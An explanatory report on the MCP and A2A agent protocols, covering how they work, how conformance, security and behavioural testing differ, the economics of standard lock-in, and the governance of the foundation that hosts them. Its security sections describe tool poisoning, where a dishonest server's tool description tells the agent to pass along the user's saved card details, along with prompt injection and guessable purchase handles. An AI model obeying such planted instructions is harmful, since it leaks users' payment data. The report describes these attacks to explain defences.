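# Technical standards for AI agents: how they spread, what makes them binding, and whether the testing behind them is adequate

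## How agent protocols work and what it means to test one

An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out tasks over several steps, with limited human direction. A program that finds a hotel, checks the price against the user's budget and pays for the room is an agent, while a chatbot that only recommends a hotel is not. To do this work, an agent has to exchange messages with other companies' software, such as an airline's booking system, a bank's payment system or sometimes another agent. A protocol is a published set of rules for such messages. If agents and tools from different makers follow the same protocol, they can work together without custom code for each pairing, which engineers call interoperability.

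The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic released in November 2024, sets the rules for how an agent accesses tools and data. The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) sets the rules for how one agent finds another and hands it a task. Google released A2A on 9 April 2025 (Bhagwat, 2026, *What is the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol?*) and gave it to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts open-source software, that June. Other agent protocols exist, but Predoaia, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination*, identify these two as the most popular among developers, based on reported adoption and activity on the code-sharing site GitHub.

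### Booking a trip

Suppose a user in London asks a travel assistant for a flight to Lisbon and a hotel there from 9 to 11 March, for less than £700 in total. The model inside the assistant first picks a flight-search tool that an airline offers. The assistant calls the tool over MCP and gets back a few flights. Instead of a simple search tool, the hotel chain runs its own agent, which can handle dates, room types and loyalty points, so the assistant sends that agent a task over A2A. Once it has both answers, the assistant shows the user the total and asks for approval before it pays.

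Safeguards at several points should stop the assistant from going wrong: the airline's login, a spending cap, a log of what the assistant did, and the approval prompt before payment. Such safeguards are called controls. A protocol can leave room for a control, or describe it in detail, but a given product may not have it switched on.

### How an agent reaches a tool over MCP

MCP divides the work among a host, its clients and the servers they connect to. The Model Context Protocol project describes the host as the application the user interacts with, here the travel assistant. The host holds the full conversation, coordinates the AI model, decides which connections to allow and handles the user's consent. The clients run inside the host, one for each server, and pass messages back and forth. An MCP server is a program that offers tools or data to agents over MCP, and it can run on the user's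 own computer or on a remote machine. Servers are supposed to receive only the context they need, without access to the whole conversation or to one another. The airline's server gets the dates and the cities, but not what the user typed about the conference two messages earlier. The host enforces this separation, so a badly designed host can break it.

A server can offer data (which MCP calls "resources"), reusable templates for instructing a model ("prompts"), and tools, which are functions the agent can run. Tools matter most here because the agent uses them to act on the world.

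The exchange begins with a list. The client sends a `tools/list` request and the server returns an entry for each tool: a name, a description in ordinary language, and a schema, meaning a machine-readable account of the inputs the tool accepts. The host places these entries before the model together with the user's request. If the model selects the flight search, it also composes the inputs, and the client sends a call along these lines:

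```
{"id": 7, "method": "tools/call",
 "params": {"name": "search_flights",
            "arguments": {"from": "LHR", "to": "LIS",
                          "date": "2027-03-09"}}}
```

The server runs the search and sends back a result with the same `id`. The host adds that result to the model's input, and the model goes on to the next step. If the model has supplied a date in the past, the server returns an error in plain words so that the model can correct the date and try again. If the server needs something from the user halfway through, such as confirmation that a fare is non-refundable, it returns an `input_required` result. The client collects the answer and repeats the original call with the answer attached.

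In older software, a programmer who connects a website to an airline reads the airline's documentation once and writes the call by hand, and the finished program runs without the documentation. Under MCP, the language model reads the tool descriptions itself, at the moment of use. They arrive as text alongside the user's request, and a language model does not reliably distinguish information from instructions. A dishonest server could describe its tool as a flight search and add that the caller should first pass along the user's saved card details. Security researchers call this tool poisoning. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *MCPGuard* that earlier work on threats to MCP put it among the central risks, together with prompt injection, the planting of instructions in text that a model will process.

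Tool descriptions can also cause trouble when nobody intends harm. Their free text is loosely constrained on purpose, so that servers are quick to build. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *From Docs to Descriptions* that descriptions often misstate or omit important facts about what a tool does, and that agents behave worse as a result.

Technical specifications use capitalised words to show how binding each rule is. MUST marks an obligation, SHOULD marks a recommendation that an implementer can set aside for good reason, and MAY marks an option. Under Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), the part of the specification that governs tool calls, servers MUST validate inputs, control access, limit the rate of calls and clean up their outputs. Clients MUST treat a tool's annotations, which are optional labels about its behaviour, as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.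 But the specification uses only SHOULD when it says that a person should always be able to refuse a call and that applications should show that person what a tool is about to receive. A travel assistant that books without asking anyone can therefore comply with the letter of the specification. Before the latest revision, the trade publication TechInformed reported that MCP's developers had conceded that the protocol cannot itself enforce consent, privacy or tool safety, and that those who build hosts, clients and servers have to do it.

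### The revision of 28 July 2026

Until July 2026, an MCP client opened with a handshake. It sent an `initialize` message with its protocol version, identity and capabilities (the optional features it supports). The server replied with its own, and could issue a session identifier that the client then attached to every later request. This made large services harder to run, because the identifier tied each client to the copy of the server that had issued it. A company running several copies had to route each client's requests to the right one or let all the copies share a store of session data. The May announcement of the release candidate (Model Context Protocol, 2026) gave this as the practical reason for the change.

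The new version removed both the handshake and the session. Each request now carries the protocol version, the client's capabilities and normally its identity in a metadata field, so any copy of the server can handle it. Engineers call such a protocol stateless. A client can learn a server's features in advance by sending an optional `server/discover` request, which every server must support.

Applications still need some memory. The assistant may hold a seat in one call and pay for it in the next, and the airline's server has to connect the two. The tool that holds the seat can return an identifier, or handle, such as `hold_7f3a`, which the model then gives to the payment tool as an ordinary input. The Model Context Protocol (2026) release announcement says this works better than a hidden session because the model can see the handle and carry it from tool to tool.

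It also means that a handle, a string of text that passes through a language model, now links one step of a purchase to the next. The specification advises, but does not require, servers with logins to check on every call whether the caller has a right to the handle, and servers without logins to make handles hard to guess and short-lived. SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges* described the whole overhaul as shifting critical security duties from the protocol to developers and platform operators.

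That description fits the handles well, but other parts of the revision tightened the rules. To prevent unexpected prompts, a server may now question the user only while it is processing a request from that user's client, which earlier versions only recommended. Remote requests must name the method and the tool in their headers, the short labels sent ahead of a web message's contents, so that a company's gateway can block a forbidden tool without opening the message. Servers reject a request whose headers and contents don't match. Several changes concern OAuth, the web's common system for granting one program limited access to another. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), clients must check the identity of the login service whenever the service supplies it, and must never use credentials from one login service with another. The same document marks MCP's own logging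 feature for removal after at least twelve months' notice and directs developers to general-purpose logging tools.

Under Model Context Protocol's *Versioning and Compatibility* (2026), a client that supports only the new version of the protocol cannot work with a server that supports only the old one, and the reverse pairing also fails. Software that supports both, which the maintainers call "dual-era", can connect to either. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) sampled the official MCP registry, a public list where makers enter their servers so that others can find them. In November 2026, about 73% of the servers whose version they could observe still showed only the old one.

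### How one agent hands work to another over A2A

The hotel half of the trip needs different rules because the other party has its own model and tools, which its owner may not want to expose. A2A's designers started from this constraint. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* calls the approach opaque execution, meaning that agents collaborate based on what they declare and exchange, without sharing their internal plans or how their tools work. An explainer from the Agentic AI Foundation, the industry body that now hosts MCP, reduces A2A to four objects: the Agent Card, the message, the task and the artifact.

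The travel assistant first fetches the hotel agent's Agent Card, a small structured file that lists the agent's name, its abilities, the address for reaching it and the kind of login it requires. The card is stored at a standard address on the hotel chain's website, or in a registry. The assistant then sends a message asking for two nights near the conference centre for no more than £250. A message can combine text, files and structured data. If the hotel agent can answer quickly, it replies with a message. If the work will take time, it creates a task and returns an identifier that the assistant can use to follow progress. The task's output, here a booking confirmation, is called an artifact.

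A task is in one of eight states. It begins as submitted and moves to working. It can pause as input-required, when the hotel agent needs more information, or as auth-required, when it needs a further login or permission. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. Suppose the hotel agent finds a room at £230 that the guest cannot cancel, and pauses to ask whether that is acceptable. The assistant might ask the user or decide for itself based on the budget it was given, and its A2A messages would be valid in either case.

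A2A relies on ordinary web security methods. In an early version of the specification, from 2025, each client had to obtain credentials through some process outside the protocol. The client attaches them to every request, in the same headers that a web browser or phone app would use, and the server must authenticate each request according to the scheme on its Agent Card. One such scheme in the current version is an API key, a long secret string that identifies the caller. Authentication helps establish who is calling, but not whether the agent at the other end is competent or honest. The Agent Card doesn't establish that either, because the agent's owner writes it. Google Cloud's reference documentation, *Package lf.a2a.v1*, describes the card as a "self-describing manifest".

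A2A, like MCP, has kept changing. The standard address for its Agent Card changed in July 2025, and a comparison from the Agentic AI Foundation shows that version 1.0 renamed the main operations and task states. Two products that both "support A2A" may therefore support different versions of it.

The roles of the two protocols also overlap more than they appear to. Predoaia and colleagues built the same small team of agents twice, once over each protocol. One agent drafted a software model from a written description, a second checked the syntax, a third checked the draft against the description, and a coordinator sent faulty drafts back for another attempt. MCP could support the whole team with less code and complexity, but the developers had to write the tracking of conversations and tasks themselves. A2A provided that tracking but required a much heavier implementation. The study covered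 one narrow scenario, and the researchers present their findings only as design observations. Still, it illustrates that each developer has to build whatever a protocol leaves out, and that no test of the protocol will cover those additions.

### Four questions and the tests that answer them

A specification is the document that contains a protocol's rules. Most developers install a software development kit (SDK), a shared code library that produces and checks the protocol's messages, rather than turning the specification into code themselves. The maintainers of the main MCP SDKs count close to half a billion downloads a month, so a mistake in one SDK can reappear in many products.

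Now suppose the travel assistant books a customer to San José in Costa Rica when she meant San José in California. Every message was in the right format and no attacker was involved, but the agent misunderstood her. Whether anyone notices, refunds her and fixes the cause depends on how the travel company runs its affairs. People who call an agent "tested" or "compliant" may mean that its messages follow the format, that it resists attacks, that it understands what customers want, or that the company running it handles mistakes well. Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others.

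| Question | Kind of test | What a tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Does the software follow the specification? | Conformance test | Sends valid and invalid messages and compares the responses with the rules |
| Is it secure? | Security test | Attacks it: guesses handles, reuses stolen credentials, plants instructions in descriptions |
| Does the agent behave well? | Behavioural test | Gives it realistic and hostile tasks and examines what it does |
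| Does the organisation manage it well? | Management audit | Examines policies and records and interviews staff |

Conformance is the easiest of these to automate, and the Model Context Protocol (MCP) has a developed system for it. The maintainers grade SDKs in three tiers. The top tier requires a 100% pass rate on the official conformance tests, the middle tier requires 80%, and the lowest has no minimum. Under a process document from the project, a proposal that changes the protocol's visible behaviour cannot become final until someone has added a test for it, along with a file that matches every MUST and SHOULD to a check or to a stated reason for having none. This requirement is meant to limit drift between SDKs. Each SDK team translates the specification from English prose into code, and tests have sometimes shown that two supposedly compliant SDKs behave differently.

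Sun and colleagues define the drift as a conformance gap, the set of constraints in the specification that an SDK does not enforce. In their simplest example, a field for the priority a server gives to cost must be between 0 and 1, but the official Python SDK accepted the value 1001.

Under the same process document, failure to meet a SHOULD produces only a warning, and conformance tests cover only what another program could observe from outside, such as messages, status codes and headers. They don't cover what the host displays on the user's screen. This excludes the approval prompt, which is only a recommendation even though it is the control most likely to have saved the traveller from Costa Rica. The process also requires no security testing beyond what a proposal's own MUSTs demand. An airline server could pass every check and still let a stranger cancel someone else's seat by guessing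 `hold_7f3a`, because no one is required to turn the advice on handles into a check.

A security test would look for that flaw, but it would probably miss the San José mistake, which involves no intruder. A behavioural test is the right way to find that kind of mistake. The tester gives the agent a few hundred trips to book, some with ambiguous city names and some with web pages that contain planted instructions, and counts how often it books the wrong thing or follows an attacker's instructions. Because a model's output can vary from one run to the next, the tester has to repeat each task. The result applies to one combination of model, instructions and tools, which may not last, because the MCP specification allows a server's list of tools to change over time and a company can swap the model whenever it likes.

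A management audit examines how a company manages an agent rather than the software itself. The auditor checks who approved the agent for use, how the company handles complaints, and whether it keeps records of failures. An auditor might assess these practices against ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. A company can have exemplary procedures and still have a bad agent, at least until those procedures lead it to find and fix the problems.

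### Standards, certificates and scores

Test results are of limited use to a buyer who never sees them or cannot interpret them, so summaries of them have developed. Certification is a third party's written statement that a product or an organisation meets a standard. Accreditation is an authority's approval of the body that does the certifying or auditing. In the United Kingdom, for instance, the national accreditor UKAS assesses certification bodies, which assess companies. A firm that declares its own conformity has neither certification nor accreditation. "Trust metric" is a looser term for any score, rating or pass mark meant to show others how far they can rely on an agent, whoever issues it and on whatever basis.

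A formal standard is one that a recognised body, such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), has adopted, usually after drafting by committee and a vote. A de facto standard is a specification that most of a market follows although no authority requires it. MCP is the obvious example, and the US National Security Agency uses that term for it in its guidance on securing the protocol, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026). Most ISO standards are voluntary until a law or a contract refers to them, while a de facto standard can be very hard to refuse if every customer expects it. When buyers, insurers or platforms make a voluntary standard a condition of doing business, they create a de facto compliance regime, in which firms comply although no law requires them to.

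People disagree about how to make and enforce such standards for agents. Some would let industry protocols converge through use and improve as faults are found. Others want public and international bodies to set the rules, arguing that the firms now writing them answer mainly to their own customers. A third group favors certificates, trust scores and insurance, which could reward careful firms without waiting for legislation. All three approaches face the problem of superficial adoption, since firms may adopt a control in name without using or testing it. If thousands of firms depend on the same weak control, they may fail together, or one failure may spread, causing more harm than any of them planned for. Whether agent protocols create this systemic risk depends on facts that the groups interpret differently: what makes a voluntary standard binding, whether firms put a protocol's controls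 into use along with the protocol, and how much the tests and audits detect.

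## The case for letting industry protocols converge through use

The Linux Foundation, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) and the companies behind MCP and A2A want the standards for AI agents to emerge from use. Someone publishes a protocol, anyone may build on it for free, and developers fix faults as they find them. In the AAIF's 2025 launch announcement, the payments company Block said the foundation would keep agentic AI "shaped by the community and driven by merit". It is easy to show that a common protocol saves work, but harder to determine whether the most widely adopted protocol will also be the best. Economists have studied that question since the 1980s.

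### What a common protocol saves

Suppose 20 AI applications all need to use the same 50 tools. Without a common protocol, each pairing needs its own connector, so developers must write and maintain 20 × 50 = 1,000 connectors. With a common protocol, each application and each tool needs only one adapter, for a total of 20 + 50 = 70. Adding a 51st tool would then take one new adapter instead of 20 new connectors. A start-up with one good tool can therefore reach all 20 applications by writing a single adapter, the same number a large company would need for that tool.

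The same problem arises when agents connect to each other, since 30 agents form 435 possible pairs. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026) describes engineers in supply chains and finance who had to write new code each time they connected agents built on different frameworks. Most of the cost came from those connections rather than from the agents.

These sums cover only the code that carries messages. The travel assistant's developer still has to decide, for the airline and again for the hotel chain, which tools to allow and when the assistant should stop and ask the traveller. But shared code can also help with security. The July 2026 revision of MCP closed a gap in how clients check login services, and its maintainers had updated SDKs ready in four programming languages the same day. With custom connectors, the same fix could have meant changing 1,000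 separate pieces of code.

### Why newcomers follow the crowd

Michael Katz and Carl Shapiro set out the basic economics in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (1985). Some products, such as telephones, become more valuable to each user as more people use compatible ones. Buyers of such a product must guess which network will grow large, and if enough of them make the same guess, their purchases can make it come true.

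Take two protocols, X and Y, that do the same job. Y is better by 2 units of value. Each existing adopter of a protocol adds 0.1 units for the next one, who gains one more partner to connect to. A newcomer compares:

- X: 0.1 × (number of X adopters)
- Y: 2 + 0.1 × (number of Y adopters)

The newcomer chooses X once X leads by more than 2 ÷ 0.1 = 20 adopters. If X has 25 adopters and Y has none, X offers 2.5 units against Y's 2. The newcomer joins X, which raises the lead to 26 and gives the next newcomer even more reason to choose X, despite Y's better design.

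Suppose 100 newcomers arrive and all choose X. Its network of 125 is now worth 12.5 units to each member. If all 125 moved to Y together, each would get 14.5 units, minus the cost of rewriting their software. Even if the newcomers had agreed on Y in advance, they could not have got 14.5 units each unless the first 25 adopters moved too, because a network of 100 on Y would have given each of them only 12.

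W. Brian Arthur's *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (1989) showed how a lead like this can begin by accident. In his model, adopters with different tastes arrive in random order, and each at first picks the technology that suits them. If one technology happens to get far enough ahead, even people who would otherwise prefer the other one choose the leader, and the market locks in. Joseph Farrell and Garth Saloner's *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation* (1985) found that firms that all prefer a new standard will move to it if they know one another's preferences. If they are unsure, they may all stay with the old one, an outcome called excess inertia. The paper also examined how far communication between the firms could solve this problem. The possibility that it might help is one argument for giving rivals a place to discuss their plans.

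Suppose that Y's 2-unit advantage is entirely better security, and that buyers cannot see it. A newcomer then treats the two designs as equal and chooses X as soon as it leads by a single adopter. If buyers can see a quarter of the advantage, 0.5 units, Y can trail by up to 5 adopters and still attract newcomers. Buyers who cannot see security choose on other grounds, such as ease of use or an early start, so whether the winning protocol is secure is a matter of luck. The problem is worse if the harm falls on somebody else, such as a traveller whose card details leak, because then even a well-informed company has less reason to pay for the safer design.

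Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued in *Why Information Security Is Hard* (2001) that the early race for adopters makes this worse. A company that wants its platform to win has to attract outside developers, and strict security gets in their way, so the company has a reason to launch first and add security later. MCP's history roughly fits his account. The first version, released in November 2024, had no rules for authorisation, and the maintainers added them in March 2025.

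Supporters of convergence can cite the same history, since the maintainers did add the rules, and a single correction then applied to everyone who updated. On this view, a protocol doesn't have to be secure when it becomes dominant, as long as its developers can change it afterwards. MCP's developers have changed it a good deal, but users also have to install the changes, and in November most of the servers that Wang, Zhu and colleagues could observe had not yet adopted the July revision.

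### Why rivals gave their protocols away

A company that builds on a competitor's protocol takes the risk that, once thousands of products depend on it, the owner could change the rules to favour its own software or begin to charge for access. Companies that expect this will hold back, and the network will stay small. The original developer can make this much harder to do by giving the protocol to a body that no single company owns. The developer gives up some control, but it can still profit from products that become more useful as more tools connect to them, such as Anthropic's AI models and Google's cloud services.

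Google donated A2A to the Linux Foundation eleven weeks after releasing it. *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation* (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025) lists Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Salesforce among the companies that formed the new project with Google. Anthropic gave MCP to the AAIF on 9 December 2025, about thirteen months after releasing it. By then, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft Copilot all supported MCP, according to the Model Context Protocol (2025) announcement. Rivals had therefore adopted MCP while Anthropic still owned it, so convergence did not need a neutral owner to begin. Neutral ownership may still help keep rivals on the same protocol as they invest more and have more to lose.

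David Nalley, the chair of the AAIF's governing board, credits the move to neutral governance with enabling OpenAI and Anthropic to build MCP Apps together (*AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*, 2026). This extension, launched on 26 January 2026, lets a tool display forms and charts inside a chat. ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft's code editor all support it, so a developer can write an interface once for all of them. Nobody can know whether the two companies would have cooperated anyway, and they built the extension partly on earlier work by OpenAI and by a community project.

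### Who funds and runs the Agentic AI Foundation

The AAIF is a directed fund under the Linux Foundation, meaning a budget that the foundation sets aside for a particular purpose. It began with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, Block contributed an open-source agent called goose, and OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, a format for files that tell coding agents how to work on a software project.

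Member companies fund the foundation, in three tiers. The eight founding Platinum members are Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Willison (2025), in *Agentic AI Foundation*, puts the Platinum fee at $350,000, which would come to $2.8 million from the eight. The launch announcement also named 18 Gold members, including IBM, Salesforce and SAP, and 23 Silver members, for a total of 49. Another 97 companies joined in February 2026, among them JPMorgan Chase, American Express and the Chinese manufacturer Huawei. Axios (2026) reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* that the foundation had more than 250 members by August.

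Members who pay the foundation more have more influence, at least at the top. Each Platinum member has one seat on the Technical Committee, which sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals to join. A representative from Shopify sits on the governing board for the Gold members as a group. Nalley works for Amazon Web Services. Seven working groups sit below these bodies and cover subjects such as identity, security and regulation. Members of any tier can take part in them, but Platinum and Gold members chair them. The Technical Committee records its meetings, and anyone may watch.

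The AAIF's committees don't write MCP's rules. A separate group of Core Maintainers, including employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, helps decide which proposals enter each version, and anyone can take an idea to one of the MCP project's working groups. In November 2026 the project adopted a six-month release schedule, with the next version due on 30 March 2027. In the last month before a release, an urgent fix can be added only by a full vote of the Core Maintainers.

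A2A joined the AAIF on 17 August 2026, after fourteen months elsewhere in the Linux Foundation, so the AAIF now hosts both of the main agent protocols. Its executive director, Mazin Gilbert, told Axios that companies want "the whole stack to be open", meaning every layer of software that an agent depends on. A rival protocol, IBM's Agent Communication Protocol, had already merged into A2A in August 2025, a good example of the convergence that supporters predict.

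### What the adoption figures show

MCP has grown very quickly as measured by monthly SDK downloads, the usual metric. The Python and TypeScript SDKs together had more than 97 million monthly downloads in December 2025. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) put monthly downloads at over 400 million, four times the level at the start of the year. The maintainers published a figure of close to half a billion the same day, which covers the four main SDKs.

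Download counts are a poor measure of how many people use the SDK. Many companies automatically rebuild and test their software whenever a programmer changes it, and each rebuild may download the SDK again. A team that rebuilds one product 40 times a day could add 1,200 downloads a month without gaining a customer. Conversely, a company can download the SDK once and serve millions of people with it. The running totals are also approximate. *All Repositories*, a tracker of MCP's code projects, warns that npm, the main public library of JavaScript packages, publishes no all-time count, so the tracker adds up its own as a rough guide to the trend. Still, downloads show that developers' interest has risen steeply, since nothing suggests that more frequent rebuilding alone explains a fourfold rise in seven months.

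Counts of MCP servers depend on what people count. The AAIF's launch announcement mentioned more than 10,000 published servers, while Anthropic's directory for Claude listed just over 950 in July 2026. Anthropic decides what appears in its directory, so the other servers may still be in use, but most published servers don't reach Claude's users through the directory.

Figures on actual use are better evidence. The Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026) reports that ChatGPT users' tool calls in August were 98 times their January level. It gives no absolute number, so the January level may have been small. OpenAI was also making connected tools easier to find at the time. In addition, a single request can produce several calls. Preparing for a meeting, for example, can involve a calendar, an email account and a file store. The email company Resend passed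 a million MCP calls in a month. Honeycomb, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, said in July that agents now make nearly 20% of its customers' interactive queries. This figure is more informative than most because it compares agents with the product's other users.

The public evidence for A2A is weaker. More than 150 organisations back it. Huawei has made it the standard way for its phone assistant to hand tasks to apps, and Tencent is using it to connect WeChat to phone assistants, so that a user can ask an assistant to start a call. Google, Microsoft and Amazon support it in their cloud services. These are serious commitments by large companies, but neither they nor the number of backers shows how many tasks agents exchange through A2A. A buyer also can't tell from the figures for either protocol whether anyone has switched on the approval prompts and spending caps.

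### Where protocols still compete

If use leads to convergence, the number of protocols should fall, but in some areas it is rising. In *The protocol proliferation problem*, Branscombe (2026) counts three protocols with the initials ACP: IBM's, one that links coding agents to code editors, and one for shopping from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe. Another proposal would move agents' messages off HTTP, the web's basic protocol, which the others rely on. David Mooter, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told her that companies are engaged in a "land grab".

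Discovery, which means finding an agent or tool, is one of the most crowded areas. Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD), a specification published in the summer of 2026, was written by people from Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, with contributions from Cisco, Nvidia, Salesforce and others. The Agentic AI Foundation lists AI Catalog, Cisco's AGNTCY project, the internet's existing address system and A2A itself as other approaches. Branscombe explains that companies care so much about discovery because whoever controls it can influence which services are easy to find, or whether some can be found at all. If the travel assistant asks for hotels in Lisbon and a discovery service returns five, a hotel that isn't among them has gained little from adopting A2A.

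Shopping protocols have multiplied too. Google's Universal Commerce Protocol covers the steps of a purchase, the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) from Google Cloud and PayPal handles authorisation to pay, and x402 lets software pay for a web service as it uses it. Visa has its own scheme. The AAIF says several of these address different parts of a purchase and do not replace one another. That is true of AP2 and A2A, which Google and PayPal designed to work together. The claim is less convincing for Google's commerce protocol and the one from OpenAI and Stripe, since both cover checkout. A shop that wants orders through both companies' assistants may have to support both protocols.

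In the earlier example, suppose two protocols compete, each of the 20 applications uses one, and all 50 tools support both. Developers then need 20 + (2 × 50) = 120 adapters, compared with 70 for one protocol and 1,000 for none. Under the same assumptions, there would have to be 20 rival protocols before building custom connectors took less work. A little fragmentation therefore adds much less work than one might expect. It does more damage to security testing, because each protocol has its own rules for logins and consent, which testers have to check separately.

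The Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) expects more protocols and wants them to connect cleanly. In its account of A2A's place among them, it proposes that different discovery systems should all return the same Agent Card, so that an agent could use any of them without learning a new format. Arthur's model, in which an early lead can decide the whole contest, also helps explain why companies are rushing to launch their own protocols before a winner emerges. Connections to tools have largely settled on MCP, while several outcomes are still possible for discovery and shopping.

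### The Interoperable Context letter

More recently, on 7 December 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft, Nvidia and the software company Notion published an open letter, Interoperable Context. They want people to be able to move from one agent to another without losing the context that makes an agent useful to them, such as their preferences, trusted sources and ways of working. The signatories commit to adopting existing standards, including MCP and AGENTS.md, and to developing new ones together where none exist.

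The letter's examples are documents, shared knowledge bases, and reusable instructions and plugins. A marketing team, for instance, could run several companies' agents from one set of files. But the letter also says that users and platforms may reasonably expect some information to stay within one agent or platform, including conversation histories, memories and personalisation. It also makes an allowance for proprietary information about models and systems.

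These exceptions cover much of what would make a user reluctant to leave. Suppose the traveller has used the same assistant for two years. Under the letter's examples, she could take a document listing her loyalty numbers and budget rules. The assistant may also have worked out from forty past trips that she avoids early flights and will pay more for a quiet room, but under the letter, the assistant's maker could withhold that information. Caution is reasonable because memories can contain sensitive details that a user wouldn't want to pass to another company. Letting the user decide could protect her privacy, but the letter includes no commitment to give her that choice.

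The letter also sets no deadline and no test that outsiders could use to check whether a signatory had kept its word. Anthropic, Google and Amazon are not among the signatories. That doesn't show that they oppose the idea, and Anthropic created MCP, the first standard the letter names. But all three are top-tier members of the AAIF, as are OpenAI and Microsoft, so membership in the same foundation has not yet led all five companies to make this commitment.

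### Lock-in and the power of large firms

Supporters of convergence through use argue that a protocol can still be revised after it wins, so the industry need not get stuck with a poor design, as critics fear. The July 2026 revision of MCP is strong evidence for this, since the maintainers dropped sessions even though doing so broke compatibility with older software. On this account, adopters are locked into a group of maintainers and a process, both of which can change in response to criticism. Adoption of the new version has been slow, which weakens the argument but does not refute it.

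A second answer is that if the maintainers of open-source software behave badly, anyone may copy the code and start a rival version, known as a fork. In the worked example, this threat weakens as the protocol gains adopters. Once the protocol has 125 adopters, a fork with none would have to be better by more than 12.5 units to attract its first independent user. A fork becomes realistic mainly when several large adopters leave together, which gives companies such as Google and Microsoft bargaining power that a small developer doesn't have.

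The worry about dominance arises because a handful of very large companies fund the AAIF, fill its Technical Committee and sell the assistants through which most people will meet agents. Open protocols partly limit what these companies can do with their position, since a small toolmaker can write a single adapter and approach every platform. But no protocol requires Anthropic to list that tool in Claude's directory, or a discovery service to rank it fairly, so power can shift from controlling how tools connect to controlling which tools users find.

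The AAIF answers that its members compete with one another, and that such a broad group would fall apart if any one of them took control. This is a good reason to expect Google and Microsoft to stop each other from bending A2A towards their own products. Their rivalry offers less protection where the large companies want the same thing. For example, they might all prefer that asking for a user's consent stays a recommendation, or that an assistant's memories stay with its provider. Governments and large buyers can push back from outside, but all the seats that Nalley describes on the board and the Technical Committee belong to member companies.

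## The case for public and international standards

Travellers and small hotels will have to live with the rules in MCP and A2A, but they have no seats on the Agentic AI Foundation's board. People who want public bodies to lead see this as the central problem, because a protocol that affects how software spends money and handles personal data has consequences for people who never chose it. They think the rules should come from a body that answers to the public, or at least has to listen to more than its paying members. They have in mind government agencies, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the United States, and recognised standards organisations, such as ISO.

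### What public bodies could add

Governments already have rough criteria for judging whether a standards process is legitimate. In 2000 a World Trade Organization (WTO) committee listed six principles: transparency, openness, impartiality and consensus, effectiveness and relevance, coherence, and attention to the needs of developing countries. The Agentic AI Foundation does well on transparency, and on relevance because developers use MCP so widely. It does worse on openness and impartiality because membership and committee seats cost money.

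ISO's members are national standards bodies, one for each country, and their delegations can include regulators, academics and consumer groups as well as companies. A draft standard is approved if at least two-thirds of the votes from countries that take part in the committee are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. Companies have no vote of their own, so if Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted to weaken a rule on consent, they would have to win over a large majority of countries. To make the same change in MCP, they would have to persuade a small group of Core Maintainers, some of whom they employ.

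Where competition gives companies too little reason to be careful, a public standard with legal backing could also set a minimum level of care for all companies. If the law required an approval prompt before each payment, a careful travel company would no longer lose customers to a rival that skips the prompt to make booking faster. For this to work, governments would have to be willing to write standards into laws or contracts.

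### The US AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. CAISI used to be the US AI Safety Institute, and ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) describes it as the government's main point of contact for companies on testing commercial AI. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* justifies the initiative on the grounds that, without confidence that agents are reliable and can work together, companies may face a fragmented market and slow adoption.

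NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes an initiative with three parts. The first is support for industry-led standards and for US leadership in international standards bodies. The agency will hold technical meetings, look for gaps in existing standards and publish voluntary guidelines. The second is support for open-source protocols, including National Science Foundation funding to make them more secure. The third is research on agent security and identity, including security evaluations that consumers could use to compare products.

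This programme is much milder than some advocates of public leadership would like. NIST has no power to regulate private companies and no plans for a rival to MCP. It convenes, tests and advises, while industry writes the protocols. Gunter Ollmann, chief technology officer of the security company Cobalt Labs, welcomes that approach but said in SiliconANGLE's *NIST launches AI Agent Standards Initiative as autonomous AI moves into production* (2026) that "standards alone will not prevent abuse" and that companies also need continuous testing and simulated attacks.

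The most detailed early document is a concept paper that another part of NIST, the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence, published twelve days before the launch. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposes building a working example in NIST's laboratories from commercial products and publishing a guide to the lessons learned. The center asked the public how companies should identify agents, limit what they can do, record their actions and contain the damage from prompt injection. The standards it is considering include MCP, OAuth and several older systems for managing identity inside companies.

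### Who the agent is and for whom it acts

The easiest way for the traveller to let her assistant book a flight is to give it her airline password. The airline sees an ordinary login. If the assistant buys the wrong ticket, the airline's records show that she bought it, and nobody can easily prove otherwise. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post of 27 August 2026, warns that people already share passwords with agents at home and at work.

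The alternative is to give the agent its own identity, made up of a unique name and a secret cryptographic key. The agent proves its identity by signing messages with the key. A system called SPIFFE already issues such identities to programs running inside a company.

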